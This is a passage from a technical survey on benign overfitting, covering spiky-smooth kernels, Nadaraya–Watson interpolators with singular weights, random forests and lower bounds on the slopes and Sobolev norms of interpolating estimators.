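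Haas and colleagues write ρ_n both for the penalty per data point and for the coefficient in the kernel, although the coefficient is n times larger. Their conditions have to apply to the penalty per point, λ_n, so the coefficient is nλ_n. If the conditions applied to the coefficient instead, they would allow it to be n^(−1/5), which makes the penalty per point n^(−1.2). For a Sobolev kernel of order 5.5 on a ten-dimensional sphere, that is below n^(−2s/d) = n^(−1.1), and their Theorem 6 proves that ridge regression is inconsistent below that level. The rest of their proof still works with nλ_n, since a larger coefficient only tightens the bounds.

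The condition on γ_n makes K_spike close to the identity. The closest-pair bound from the first section implies that, with probability close to one, all training points are at least n^(−(2+α)/d) apart. The Laplace spike falls off as exp(−distance/γ), so setting γ to that lower bound divided by β·ln n makes every off-diagonal entry of K_spike at most n^(−β).

Each row has n − 1 such entries. By Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds how far eigenvalues can lie from the diagonal entries, every eigenvalue of K_spike lies within n^(1−β) of 1. The value β = 9/4 + α/2 is large enough to offset the remaining factors of n in the proof. The condition contains a logarithm because the spike's tail is exponential. For Gaussian spikes, Haas and colleagues obtain a similar condition with the squared width instead of the width.

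With n = 10,000 and α = 0.5, the largest allowed width in two dimensions is 0.00000043, while the spacing is 0.01. In ten dimensions, the largest allowed width is 0.0043 and the spacing is 0.40. The spikes can be much wider in high dimension because the closest pair of points is farther apart. The condition is sufficient, but the theorem does not show that somewhat wider spikes would fail.

The spikes add little to the average risk. Each has a volume of order γ^d, which is below n^(−(2+α)), so n spikes together add less than about σ²·n^(−(1+α)). In the two-dimensional example, they add about three billionths of the mean squared residual. Haas and colleagues bound the average squared gap between the interpolant and the ridge fit, from all sources, by a constant times 1/n. The interpolant is therefore consistent because the ridge fit is.

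The theorem needs only weak assumptions about the data. The probability that an input falls within distance t of any given location must be at most of order t^β for some β > 0, which rules out inputs that repeat exactly. A density bounded from above satisfies this with β = d. If the inputs lie on a curve or surface inside the space, β is smaller than d, the two closest inputs are closer together, and the exponent (2+α)/d in the width becomes (2+α)/β. The noise need not be Gaussian, and f* need not be smooth. An appendix version of the theorem also allows spikes of almost any decaying shape, if their width shrinks exponentially in n.

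### How fast the average risk falls

Consistency alone could be very slow. Remark 9 of Haas and colleagues gives a rate for f* in a Sobolev space of order s*. It requires f* to be bounded, the density of the inputs to lie between two positive constants, and the noise to have moments that grow no faster than a Gaussian-like limit allows. The smooth kernel must have a Sobolev space of order s greater than both s* and d/2. With a penalty λ_n of order n^(−s/(s*+d/2)), and spikes slightly narrower than before, the average risk is at most

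C·n^(−s*/(s*+d/2))·log² n

with probability close to one.

Without the logarithm, this is the minimax rate, the fastest rate at which any estimator's worst-case risk over such functions can fall. Haas and colleagues take the matching lower bound, for s* above d/2, from Fischer and Steinwart. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) obtains the same exponent, written as 2s/(2s+d), for unperturbed test inputs.

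The logarithmic factor matters at ordinary sample sizes. With s* = 2 and d = 3, the minimax rate is n^(−4/7), which falls by a factor of 14 as n grows from 10,000 to a million. The bound with log² n falls only by a factor of 6. The log² n comes from the bound for ridge regression and not from the spikes, which contribute a term of order 1/n that is smaller than the minimax rate for every s*.

The rate also determines how the spike's coefficient ρ = nλ_n should change with n, depending on the smooth kernel. If s equals s* + d/2, then λ_n is of order 1/n and ρ stays constant. This agrees with a result reviewed by Kanagawa and colleagues, that when the kernel is d/2 smoother than f*, ridge regression reaches the optimal rate with a penalty per point of σ²/n, which makes ρ the noise variance. ρ has to grow with n if the kernel is rougher than this, and shrink if it is smoother. For s* = 2, d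 = 3 and n = 10,000, leaving out constants, ρ is about 3.7 when s = 3 and about 0.02 when s = 5. In both cases, the spikes in the fitted function are the size of the residuals.

Haas and colleagues conclude that, with the right kernel, overfitting is "neither intrinsically helpful nor harmful" for prediction. Exact interpolation then reaches the same convergence rate as ridge regression with the best penalty.

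### Why the inconsistency theorems still hold

Theorems 1 and 8 of Haas and colleagues seem to contradict each other. If both parts of the spiky-smooth kernel are Laplace kernels, it generates the same functions as the ordinary Laplace kernel. More generally, Haas and colleagues prove that if two kernels have the same function space, their sum has that space too, with a norm within constant factors of either kernel's norm. Each kernel in the sequence therefore belongs to the class for which Theorem 1 proves interpolation inconsistent, at least when s lies between d/2 and 3d/4.

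The conflict disappears because the constant factors depend on γ and ρ. Theorem 1 holds one norm fixed while n grows, and condition (N) limits the estimator's size in that norm. By the earlier estimates, n spikes of width γ have a squared Sobolev norm of order n·γ^(d−2s), whereas the ordinary interpolant's is only about n^(2s/d). For the Laplace kernel in three dimensions, where s = 2, with α = 0.5, the norm of the spiky-smooth interpolant is n^(1/4) times the minimum, leaving out logarithms and constants. This factor is 10 at n = 10,000 and grows without bound, so condition (N) fails.

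The lower bound of Karhadkar and colleagues agrees with this calculation. For interpolants with C times the minimum norm, their bound in this case is proportional to C^(−6), which is n^(−1.5) for the spiky-smooth interpolant. The spikes contribute n·γ³ to the average risk, which is also n^(−1.5). The bound still applies to this interpolant, but it goes to zero as n grows.

The theorems of Rakhlin and Zhai and of Buchholz allow the kernel to change with n, but only by rescaling a single width. The spiky-smooth kernel has two widths, and only one of them shrinks as n grows.

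If a user froze the kernel at one value of n and kept adding data, Theorem 1 would apply again and the risk would stop falling, but only at an enormous sample size. In three dimensions, with n = 10,000 and α = 0.5, the allowed spike width is 0.00002. A few of the closest pairs would begin to share a spike at around ten million points, and typical neighbours only at around 10¹⁴. By this rough calculation, one kernel with extremely narrow spikes could work for every data set anyone is likely to collect, although it is inconsistent in the limit.

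Haas and colleagues know of no rigorous proof that a single fixed kernel can be consistent in the limit. They cite a heuristic analysis by Mallinar and colleagues, which suggests that the candidates are kernels whose eigenvalues fall about as slowly as 1/i, up to a power of log i. The eigenvalues of Sobolev kernels fall faster than that.

Haas and colleagues point out that spiky-smooth kernels have the same function space as ordinary kernels but make very different predictions. Some researchers had argued that depth makes no difference to very wide ReLU networks because the NTKs of shallow and deep networks have the same function space, but a shared function space is not enough to show this.

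### Ridge regression with the noise pasted back in

In terms of average risk, the method is ridge regression with the noise added back at the training points. All the predictive accuracy comes from the ridge fit, and the proof of Theorem 8 relies on that fit being consistent. The user must choose ρ as carefully as a ridge penalty, since a value that is too small lets noise into the smooth part and one that is too large flattens the signal. Dropping the spike terms from the formula leaves the ridge fit, which is as accurate on average, so the construction offers no evidence that fitting noise improves prediction.

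The spiky-smooth interpolant is a less trivial example than a consistent estimator with its values changed at the n training points, because it is continuous. With Gaussian kernels for both parts, it has derivatives of every order. It is also the minimum-norm interpolant of a valid kernel, so gradient descent without a penalty or early stopping converges to it.

The spiky-smooth kernel provides the regularisation that would otherwise come from the training procedure, and training also converges quickly. The spike term keeps every eigenvalue of the kernel matrix above roughly ρ, so by the gradient flow formula in the previous section, training fits all the labels in a time of order n/ρ, or 1/λ. With s = 3, s* = 2, d = 3 and n = 10,000, this time is about 2,700, compared with n^(2s/d) = 100 million for the smooth kernel alone.

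The spiky-smooth kernel shows that benign overfitting in kernel regression does not require high dimension. Haas and colleagues argue that whether overfitting is benign depends instead on the smoothness of the estimator.

The construction explains less about the methods people use, because the spikes appear only because its designers put them into the kernel. Haas and colleagues extend the idea to wide networks by changing the activation function, so the result does not apply to standard ReLU networks.

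The theorems also cover only average risk at unperturbed inputs. Hou and colleagues prove that when this same estimator is trained by gradient flow, its adversarial risk diverges even though its average risk goes to zero.

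## Other estimators that fit noise with narrow spikes

Kernel regression is only one way to get a smooth fit with narrow spikes. An older method averages the labels with weights that become infinite at the training points. Twenty-five years before Haas and colleagues built their kernel, statisticians proved that this method can overfit benignly in fixed dimension.

### Averaging with infinite weights

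The Nadaraya–Watson estimator predicts a weighted average of the labels,

f̂(x) = Σ yᵢ w(x − xᵢ) / Σ w(x − xᵢ),

where w gives nearby points more weight. If w is bounded, the average smooths the noise away and misses the labels. If w(u) = ‖u‖^(−a) for some exponent a > 0, the weight on yᵢ grows without limit as x approaches xᵢ while the other weights stay finite, so the prediction tends to yᵢ. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of statistical theory, describes this kind of estimate as a smooth one with small spikes added at the data points.

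Suppose the training points lie at every multiple of 0.2 on a line and f* is zero. Every label is 0 except the one at the origin, which is wrongly 1. If only points within distance 1 of x count, there are ten of them for the inputs below, and a plain average of their labels gives 0.10. The weighted averages are:

| Exponent a | x = 0.1 (halfway to the next point) | x = 0.001 | x = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
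| 1/4 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With exponent 1/4, the prediction halfway between points is close to the plain average, and the wrong label has at least half of the total weight only within 0.00007 of its own point. With exponent 2, the wrong label still has 42% of the weight halfway to the neighbouring point.

### Which exponents work

Donald Shepard proposed such weights in 1968 for reconstructing surfaces from scattered measurements, with a = 2 in two dimensions. In 1998 Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Adam Krzyżak proved that the estimator with a = d is consistent in every dimension d. It has no window and no width to choose.

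The exponent d is special because of how the weights add up. The i-th nearest neighbour of x lies at a distance of about (i/n)^(1/d), so its weight is proportional to i^(−a/d). At a = d the weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, and their sum grows like ln n. Neighbours ranked 10 to 100 have about the same total weight as those ranked 100 to 1,000. The nearest label's share of the total therefore shrinks as n grows, but distant points never dominate the sum.

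The shrinking is very slow. Each training point's label has at least half of the weight within a ball around that point. For uniform inputs in a region of volume 1, the ball's volume is about 1/(n ln n), so the n balls together cover about 1/ln n of the region, which is 11% at n = 10,000 and 7% at a million. By this rough calculation, the error from noise is about σ²/ln n. Chhor, Sigalla and Tsybakov (2022), in *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression*, considered it unclear whether the estimator achieves any rate of convergence.

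The estimator also almost surely fails to converge at any fixed point, even when f* is constant, as Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) recount in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*. The ball calculation suggests that this happens because the n-th training point has a chance of about 1/(n ln n) of landing close enough to x to dominate the prediction, and these chances add up to infinity. As data accumulate, noisy labels therefore keep dominating the prediction at x, though ever more rarely.

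*Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, 2025; also titled *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*) works out what happens when a differs from d. It studies classification with labels of +1 or −1, a fraction p of which are flipped. The estimator predicts the sign of the weighted sum.

If a is greater than d, the sum of the weights converges and a few nearest neighbours determine the prediction. At a = 2d, for example, the nearest neighbour has about 61% of the weight. Barzilai and colleagues proved that overfitting is then tempered. The share of inputs on which the prediction differs from the true label is at least a constant times some power of p, and at most p times a logarithmic factor.

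If a is less than d, distant points dominate the prediction. At a = d/2, the nearest 1% of the points carry only about 10% of the weight. Barzilai and colleagues proved that for some distributions the error then stays above a positive constant however small p is, which is catastrophic overfitting by their definition. In their example, a small central group of points labelled −1 sits inside a ring of points labelled +1 that contains most of the data. The ring's points have more total weight than the central group even at the centre, so the estimator predicts +1 there.

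In a one-dimensional simulation, they put a tenth of the probability on a separate interval with label −1 and drew 2,000 points. For exponents below 1, the error quickly reached 0.1 at every noise level, so the predictor misclassified the whole minority. For exponents above 1, the error rose gradually and depended on p. When they placed the data on the surface of a sphere in three-dimensional space, the best exponent was 2, the dimension of the surface. They conclude that when the dimension of the data is unknown, it is better to overestimate it than to underestimate it.

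### Windows, polynomials and optimal rates

Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, used only the training points within a distance h of x and allowed any exponent between 0 and d/2. They proved that with h = n^(−1/(2s*+d)), the average risk falls at the minimax rate n^(−2s*/(2s*+d)) for functions of smoothness s* up to 2. Smoothness here is Hölder smoothness, which for s* ≤ 1 requires |f*(x) − f*(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^(s*) for some constant L.

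A plain average of the k labels in the window has a noise error of σ²/k. Leaving out constants, the balls in which one label has at least half of the weight cover a fraction of about k^(1−d/a) of the space. This fraction is smaller than 1/k exactly when a is less than d/2, so the spikes then add no more than the plain average's own error. At a = d/4 with 100 points in the window, the balls cover about one part in three million of the space. For large k, the total noise error at this exponent is one eighth higher than that of the plain average, and the ratio of the two errors grows without limit as a approaches d/2.

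Belkin, Hsu and Mitra obtained the same optimal rate for s* up to 1 by weighting the k nearest neighbours. They set the window width to the distance to the (k+1)th neighbour, so the window is wider where data are sparse.

An average with positive weights does not benefit from smoothness beyond 2, because at a peak of f* every other value is lower, so the average is too low by an amount of order h². For s* between 1 and 2, Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov also need the density of the inputs to be smooth, because on a slope the errors from the two sides cancel only if the points are spread evenly.

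Chhor and colleagues removed both restrictions by fitting a polynomial around x instead of taking an average. The polynomial minimises the weighted sum of squared errors at the training points, and the prediction is its value at x. As x approaches xᵢ, the weight on the squared error at xᵢ grows without bound, which forces the polynomial through yᵢ. With a suitable degree and window, this estimator reaches the minimax rate for every smoothness s* > 0.

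The right degree and window depend on s*, which nobody knows in practice. Chhor and colleagues therefore split the data in half, fit candidates for a grid of smoothness values on the first half, and pick the one that predicts the second half best. Then they swap the halves and repeat. Each of the two selected estimators interpolates only the half it was fitted on, so they blend the two with weights that favor each estimator near the points it interpolates. The blend is continuous, interpolates all the data with probability close to one, and reaches the optimal rate without knowledge of s*, as long as s* is below a preset maximum.

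An estimator with an optimal rate can still have an error that is larger by a constant factor, as in their simulation. They drew 80 points on an interval with noise variance 0.5 and fitted polynomials of degree 7, using the window that minimised the error for each kind of weight. For f*(x) = x³ − x, the mean squared error was 0.0373 with singular weights and 0.0129 with a plain window. After a running median removed the spikes, the error of the singular-weight fit also fell to 0.0129. Fitting the noise thus roughly tripled the error at this sample size.

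### Changing a plain estimator near the data

Mücke and Steinwart (2019), in *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime*, build the same shape directly from a histogram, which divides the input space into cells and predicts the average label in each. They place a tiny box around each training point and set the prediction inside it to match the label. The average risk exceeds that of the plain histogram by at most a term that grows with the number of boxes and shrinks as the boxes get smaller.

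They also build a bad inflated histogram from the same family. It has equally tiny boxes and fits every label, but the histogram underneath predicts badly. Both versions have zero training error, so a user can't tell them apart by training error alone. Haas and colleagues point out that Mücke and Steinwart extend this contrast to neural networks that minimise the training error, but that the result does not cover networks trained by gradient descent.

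Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, use a more general construction that also covers fits that only come close to the labels. They start with any good estimator and change it only within a distance τ of the training points. At each training point, they move the prediction towards the label until the gap is at most δ. For example, if the original prediction is 1, the label is 3 and δ is 0.5, the new prediction is 2.5. At other inputs within τ of the data, the new prediction may differ from the original by at most the largest correction at nearby training points. When τ = 0, the estimator changes only at the n training points, so its average risk stays the same. They use this construction to find the smallest adversarial risk that an interpolator can have.

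Chhor and colleagues consider spikes added "by hand" artificial and think this is a problematic way to adapt to unknown smoothness. The second objection seems too strong if average risk is the only criterion, because changing an adaptive estimator at n points leaves its risk the same. The first objection is fair. Singular weights instead produce the spikes from a single formula, although Chhor and colleagues concede that the result looks very spiky when plotted.

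### Random forests and the phrase "spiked-smooth"

The phrase "spiked-smooth" comes from work on classification. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015) used it for random forests, which average the predictions of many randomised decision trees. A tree divides the input space into cells, and a fully grown tree can give every training point its own cell and so fit every label. In a single tree, a wrong label makes the prediction wrong throughout its cell. Other trees place their boundaries elsewhere, so only inputs very close to the mislabelled point share its cell in most of the trees, and averaging confines the error to those inputs.

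Wyner and colleagues conjectured that AdaBoost works in the same way. AdaBoost adds trees one after another and gives more weight to the examples that earlier trees misclassified. Contrary to the usual advice, Wyner and colleagues recommended running it with large trees and without regularisation or early stopping. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra call their explanation thought-provoking but note that they did not develop a theory for it.

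Belkin, Hsu and Mitra worked out exactly what a forest predicts in one dimension when each tree places the boundary between two neighbouring training points uniformly at random. The share of trees that assign x to the right-hand point rises linearly as x moves from the left point to the right one, so with infinitely many trees the forest's prediction is a straight line from each label to the next.

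This forest interpolates, but its spikes are too wide. A wrong label's influence fades gradually and reaches zero only at the next training point. At a fraction t of the way between two neighboring points, the noise error is σ²((1 − t)² + t²), which averages to two thirds of σ² over t, however large n is. The forest is therefore inconsistent in one dimension, and averaging over trees does not by itself make spikes narrow.

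In higher dimensions, the counterpart of these straight lines is linear interpolation across triangles or their higher-dimensional analogues, with training points at the corners. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra proved that, for uniform inputs and in the limit of unlimited data, its average risk is at most 2σ²/(d + 2), which is σ²/6 in ten dimensions. The method is still inconsistent in general, but fitted noise does less harm as the dimension rises.

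### Spikes from an activation function

Haas and colleagues wanted a neural network that would develop narrow spikes during training. Simon and colleagues (2022) proved that certain kernels on the sphere can be turned into activation functions, the functions that a network's hidden units apply to their inputs.

For two inputs x and x′ of length 1 with inner product t, the theorem covers kernels that depend only on t and are valid in every dimension. Each of these kernels is a power series κ(t) = Σ bᵢtⁱ with no negative bᵢ. The translation uses Hermite polynomials hᵢ, where hᵢ has degree i. If w is a random weight vector with independent standard Gaussian entries, the average of hᵢ(w·x)·hⱼ(w·x′) is tⁱ when i = j and zero otherwise.

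A wide two-layer network with activation φ = Σ cᵢhᵢ therefore has a simple NTK. Training the output weights contributes Σ cᵢ²tⁱ. Training the hidden weights contributes t times the same kind of average for the derivative of φ, and since the derivative of hᵢ is √i·hᵢ₋₁, this gives Σ i·cᵢ²tⁱ. The total is Σ (i + 1)cᵢ²tⁱ, which equals κ(t) if

cᵢ = ±√(bᵢ/(i + 1)).

The signs are free, so many activation functions give the same kernel.

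For a Gaussian spike exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ), the squared distance on the sphere is 2 − 2t, and the coefficients are

bᵢ = e^(−2/γ)·(2/γ)ⁱ/i!.

These are largest near i = 2/γ. With γ = 1/5000, the spike consists of Hermite polynomials of degree about 10,000, which oscillate near zero like a sine wave of frequency √10,000 = 100. Haas and colleagues found that if the signs switch after every second term, the sum closely resembles

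√γ·sin(√(2/γ)·x + π/4),

which for this γ is about 0.014·sin(100x + π/4). Random signs give functions that explode for large inputs, and Haas and colleagues avoided these because they would make the gradients explode too.

A spiky-smooth kernel needs an activation that combines both parts. The smooth kernel uses low degrees and the spike uses high ones, so their coefficients barely overlap and the combined activation is roughly the sum of the two separate activations. Haas and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this approximation when both kernels are Gaussian, but the bound is loose. For γ = 1/5000 and a smooth kernel of width parameter 1, it allows a mean squared error of about 0.005, while the mean square of the sine is 0.0001. The small overlap and the experiment are both better evidence for the approximation than the bound is.

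For the experiment, Haas and colleagues added the sine to the ReLU activation and reused the setting of their kernel plot, with 15 noisy points on a circle. The two-layer network had 20,000 hidden units and an initial output of exactly zero, and they scaled its weights so that it would stay close to its NTK. They trained it by gradient descent and measured its error on 10,000 test points.

The plain ReLU network fitted the labels, but its test error got worse. The network with the added sine fitted them quickly, and its test error came close to the best possible. Haas and colleagues then separated this network's output after training into a ReLU part and a sine part. The hidden units' sines added up to match the noise at the training points and cancelled almost completely between them. The ReLU part was a smooth fit close to f*, so a user can recover the signal by dropping the sine after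 training.

The evidence is limited to an easy case, 15 points on a circle with a linear target, and the network's 20,000 units are far more than usual for so few points. Other amplitudes and frequencies performed worse, so the sine needs tuning. Haas and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept and say it remains unclear how to design such activations for more complex architectures and data.

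### How the estimators compare

Every consistent estimator in this group has a good smooth fit underneath, and its spikes occupy a vanishing share of the input space. The estimators differ in what the user has to know in advance and in how the spikes arise:

| Estimator | Adapts to unknown smoothness | Continuous | Source of the spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular weights with a sharp window | No | No, it jumps where points enter the window | Formula |
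| Chhor and colleagues | Yes, up to a preset maximum | Yes, with high probability | Formula, after selection on held-out data |
| Inflated histogram | No, the user picks the cell size | No | Added by hand |
| Peng and Yang | If the plain estimator does | Optional | Added by hand |
| Spiky-smooth kernel | No, the user picks ρ and the smooth kernel | Yes | Gradient descent |
| ReLU plus sine | Not shown | Yes | Gradient descent, in one small experiment |

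The last column matters most for whether neural networks overfit benignly. Gradient descent finds spikes only in the two bottom rows, where they are built into the design. Wide networks can also come close to singular-weight averaging. Barzilai and colleagues cite work in which networks in the NTK regime behave approximately like a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which yields consistency in certain cases. The inconsistency theorems for standard ReLU networks in fixed dimension are evidence against benign overfitting.

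## How steep the spikes must be

A narrow spike that connects a smooth curve to a noisy label has to be steep. Haas and colleagues sum up their results by saying that benign overfitting is possible "if and only if the estimator's derivatives are large enough". Whether this is true depends on how the derivatives are measured, because some measures grow as a spike narrows while others shrink.

### Three measures of steepness

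The Lipschitz constant is a function's steepest slope anywhere, so one steep spot is enough to make it large. The average squared gradient, E‖∇f(x)‖², averages the squared slope over random inputs, so a steep region counts only in proportion to its volume. Sobolev norms also integrate over the inputs, but they include higher derivatives, and only Sobolev norms of order s > d/2 correspond to kernels.

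A bump of height σ and width w has a slope of about σ/w over a volume of about w^d. For n such bumps that do not overlap, the three measures are, up to constants:

| Measure | n bumps of width w | d = 3, n = 10,000, w = 0.001 | Same, w = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | σ/w | 1,000σ | 1,000,000σ |
| Average squared gradient | σ²·n·w^(d−2) | 10σ² | 0.01σ² |
| Squared Sobolev norm, s = 2 | σ²·n·w^(d−2s) | 10⁷σ² | 10¹⁰σ² |

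Making the bumps a thousand times narrower multiplies the first and third measures by a thousand and divides the second by a thousand.

### The slopes that noisy labels force

An interpolator equals yᵢ and yⱼ at the training points xᵢ and xⱼ, so somewhere on the straight line between them its slope is at least |yᵢ − yⱼ|/‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖. If the points are close, f* is nearly the same at both, and the labels differ mainly because of noise. Two Gaussian noise terms differ by 1.13σ on average. Typical neighbours are about n^(−1/d) apart, so the slope between them reaches order σ·n^(1/d). The closest pair is about n^(−2/d) apart, so the slope there reaches order σ·n^(2/d).

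With 10,000 points in two dimensions, the slope is about 230σ between typical neighbours and 16,000σ at the closest pair. In ten dimensions, the slopes are only 3.3σ and 7.5σ.

The closest pair of points could have nearly equal labels by chance, but the expected number of pairs within a distance t·n^(−2/d) grows like t^d, so with high probability some pair at about this distance has clearly different labels. Every exact interpolator of random points therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at least order σ·n^(2/d).

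Some interpolators attain this order. Let M be the largest ratio |yᵢ − yⱼ|/‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ over all pairs, which is of order σ·n^(2/d) for Gaussian noise and smooth f*. The function

f(x) = minᵢ (yᵢ + M‖x − xᵢ‖)

passes through every label and has Lipschitz constant M. It is a terrible estimator, because between the training points it climbs to about M·n^(−1/d), which is of order σ·n^(1/d). Its average risk grows without limit.

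Another interpolator with a Lipschitz constant of the same order is benign. It adds a correction to a consistent smooth fit. The correction equals the residual at each training point and falls to zero within a distance of about n^(−2/d), with a logarithmic factor to allow for the largest residuals. These corrections have a total volume of about 1/n, so apart from logarithms they add only about σ²/n to the average risk. Harmless and harmful interpolators can therefore have Lipschitz constants of the same order, but they differ in how many of the noisy points have steep slopes around them.

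### Why harmless fits are steep near almost every noisy point

The error-volume argument for smooth kernels assumed a limit on the norm of the fit. It also works with a limit on the slopes instead, and then it applies to every interpolator, not only those from kernels.

Suppose that a fixed share κ of the training points have noise of size at least σ, and that f̂ has slope at most A·n^(1/d) near these points, for some constant A. At each of these points, f̂ is wrong by at least σ. Because its slope is limited, the error stays above σ/2 out to a distance of about a·n^(−1/d), where a = σ/(2A). A ball of this radius has volume V·a^d/n, where V is the volume of the unit ball.

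We can choose A as large as we like, because a larger A only weakens the assumption. If A is large, a is small, and few points have a neighbour within 2a·n^(−1/d). At least half of the κn balls then overlap with no other. For uniform inputs in a region of volume 1, the average risk is at least

(κn/2) · (V·a^d/n) · (σ²/4) = κ·V·a^d·σ²/8.

If a fixed share of the noisy points had steepest slopes of order n^(1/d), the factors of n would cancel and the risk could not go to zero. In a consistent interpolator, the steepest slope around nearly all noisy points must therefore grow faster than n^(1/d).

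The same calculation gives the required speed. If the slopes near a fixed share of the noisy points are at most S, the average risk R is at least of order σ²·n·(σ/S)^d. Solving for S gives

S ≥ constant · σ·n^(1/d)·(σ²/R)^(1/d).

Lowering the risk by a factor of 100 requires slopes ten times steeper in two dimensions, but slopes 1.6 times steeper are enough in ten dimensions.

If f* has smoothness s* and the interpolator reaches the minimax rate n^(−2s*/(2s*+d)), S must be at least of order σ·n^((4s*+d)/(d(2s*+d))). The exponent in this bound lies between 1/d and 2/d and approaches 2/d as s* grows. For d up to 4, Peng and Yang construct continuous interpolators that differ from an optimal estimator only within a distance τ of the training points. These keep the optimal rate if τ is at most of order n^(−(4s*+d)/(d(2s*+d))). At the largest such τ, a correction of height σ has a slope of the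 same order as the lower bound from the volume argument.

### How steep the known estimators are

A spike of the spiky-smooth kernel has a height of about σ and a width γ, so its slope is about σ/γ. With the width that Haas and colleagues allow, this is σ·n^((2+α)/d) times a logarithmic factor. For d = 2, s* = 2, α = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the slopes compare as follows, without constants and logarithms:

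| Where the slope occurs | Order | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Between typical neighbours, any interpolator | σ·n^(1/2) | 100σ |
| Near almost all noisy points, at the optimal rate | σ·n^(5/6) | 2,200σ |
| At the closest pair, any interpolator | σ·n | 10,000σ |
| At every spike of the spiky-smooth kernel | σ·n^(5/4) | 100,000σ |

The logarithmic factor and its constant multiply the last value by 23, so the spikes are about 140 times steeper than the closest pair of labels requires. The closest pair determines the one width that all spikes of this kernel share.

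Haas and colleagues point out that the spikes' derivatives can grow more slowly with n in higher dimensions. In ten dimensions, the spikes in this example have slopes of about 230σ instead of 2.3 million σ.

The averages with singular weights ‖u‖^(−a), where u is the displacement from a training point, can be steeper still. Near the point, such an estimate differs from the label by an amount proportional to ‖u‖^a, so if a is below 1, the curve meets the label in a cusp with infinite slope. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov proved optimal rates for exponents below d/2, all of which produce cusps in one and two dimensions. In three or more dimensions, an exponent between 1 and d/2 avoids them.

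### When the average slope vanishes

Suppose an interpolator in d dimensions is a smooth fit plus n bumps of height about σ and width w. The bumps are harmless on average if n·w^d goes to zero, and their average squared gradient is of order σ²·n·w^(d−2).

In one dimension this is σ²·n/w. Since w must be smaller than the spacing 1/n, the average squared gradient grows faster than n².

In two dimensions the bump width w cancels out, and the average squared slope is of order σ²·n for bumps of any ordinary shape. A bump with a logarithmic profile lowers this average, but only by a factor of about ln(1/w), so the average would approach zero only if w were far smaller than e^(−n).

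In three or more dimensions, the average squared gradient goes to zero if the spike width w shrinks faster than n^(−1/(d−2)). For d = 3, that means faster than n^(−1), and the Lipschitz constant σ/w still grows without bound. If w shrinks more slowly than n^(−1) but faster than n^(−1/3), the fit is harmless on average, but its average squared gradient grows.

The spiky-smooth kernel can reach this range. Inserting its width, without logarithms, gives an average squared gradient for the spikes of order

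σ²·n^((4−d−α(d−2))/d).

In three dimensions this shrinks only if α is at least 1, and at α = 1 it shrinks only because of the logarithm. In four or more dimensions it shrinks for every α > 0. When it shrinks, a random input almost never lands on a steep part of the function, and the steep parts are too small to matter even after their slopes are squared.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, make the same point for high-dimensional data, where a function can interpolate with an exponentially small average squared gradient. They add that classical lower bounds on the gradient do not rule this out. For example, a Poincaré inequality implies that the average squared gradient is at least a constant times the variance of the function's output, but that variance can also be exponentially small if the function is nearly constant away from the data.

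The requirement of "large enough" derivatives therefore holds for the Lipschitz constant and for high-order Sobolev norms, but not for the average squared gradient in three or more dimensions. Large derivatives are also not sufficient, since the minimum formula above gives an interpolator with very steep slopes and unbounded risk. Haas and colleagues prove that a large Sobolev norm of order s is necessary for s between d/2 and 3d/4, and that one particular sequence of kernels with such norms succeeds.

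### Why norms of order above d/2 still blow up

When s is greater than d/2, a bump's norm grows as it narrows. The Sobolev inequality in the discussion of smooth kernels implies that if a function's error falls from σ to σ/2 within a distance r of a training point, its squared norm near that point is at least of order σ²·r^(d−2s).

In a consistent interpolator, the error must fall this far within a distance much smaller than n^(−1/d) around nearly all noisy points. Adding up their contributions gives a squared norm much larger than

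σ²·n·n^((2s−d)/d) = σ²·n^(2s/d).

This holds for every consistent interpolator and every s > d/2, provided f* is smooth. When s < d, the threshold n^(2s/d) is the squared norm of the ordinary minimum-norm interpolant, so a consistent interpolator's squared norm must exceed it by a factor that grows with n.

The order-t norm of the spikes can vanish when t is below d/2. With the spiky-smooth kernel's width, it vanishes if t is less than (d/2)(1+α)/(2+α), which is 0.3d for α = 0.5. In ten dimensions with this α, the mean square of the spikes' second derivatives vanishes, while that of their fourth derivatives diverges.

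*Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* studies the ordinary interpolant in these weaker norms. It considers a kernel with a Sobolev space of any order s > d/2 and measures the error f̂ − f* in a Sobolev norm of order t between 0 and s. The expected squared error over the noise is at least of order

σ²·n^(2t/d−ε)

for every ε > 0, with high probability over the inputs. So it diverges for every t > 0, however small.

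The exponent follows from the earlier formula for the noise error of ridge regression with a penalty of λ per data point, σ²·λ^(−d/(2s))/n. A norm of order t gives more weight to components with small eigenvalues, which changes the exponent of λ to −(d+2t)/(2s). At λ = n^(−2s/d), the noise error in this norm is σ²·n^(2t/d). The ordinary interpolant fits the noise with roughly n bumps of height σ, each as wide as the spacing between data points, and the squared norm of such bumps is also σ²·n^(2t/d).

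The theorem assumes a fixed kernel as n grows, so it does not cover spiky-smooth kernels, and its conclusion probably cannot extend to them. Fischer and Steinwart proved that ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty converges at the optimal rate in norms of this type. If the spikes' norm of order t also vanishes, the ridge fit plus the spikes should converge to f* in that norm. None of these theorems proves this, but the calculation suggests that a kernel whose spikes narrow with n can interpolate noise and still recover some derivatives of f* on average.

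### Laws of robustness

A separate group of theorems gives lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits noise. They are called "laws of robustness" because a function with a small Lipschitz constant cannot change much when its input changes slightly.

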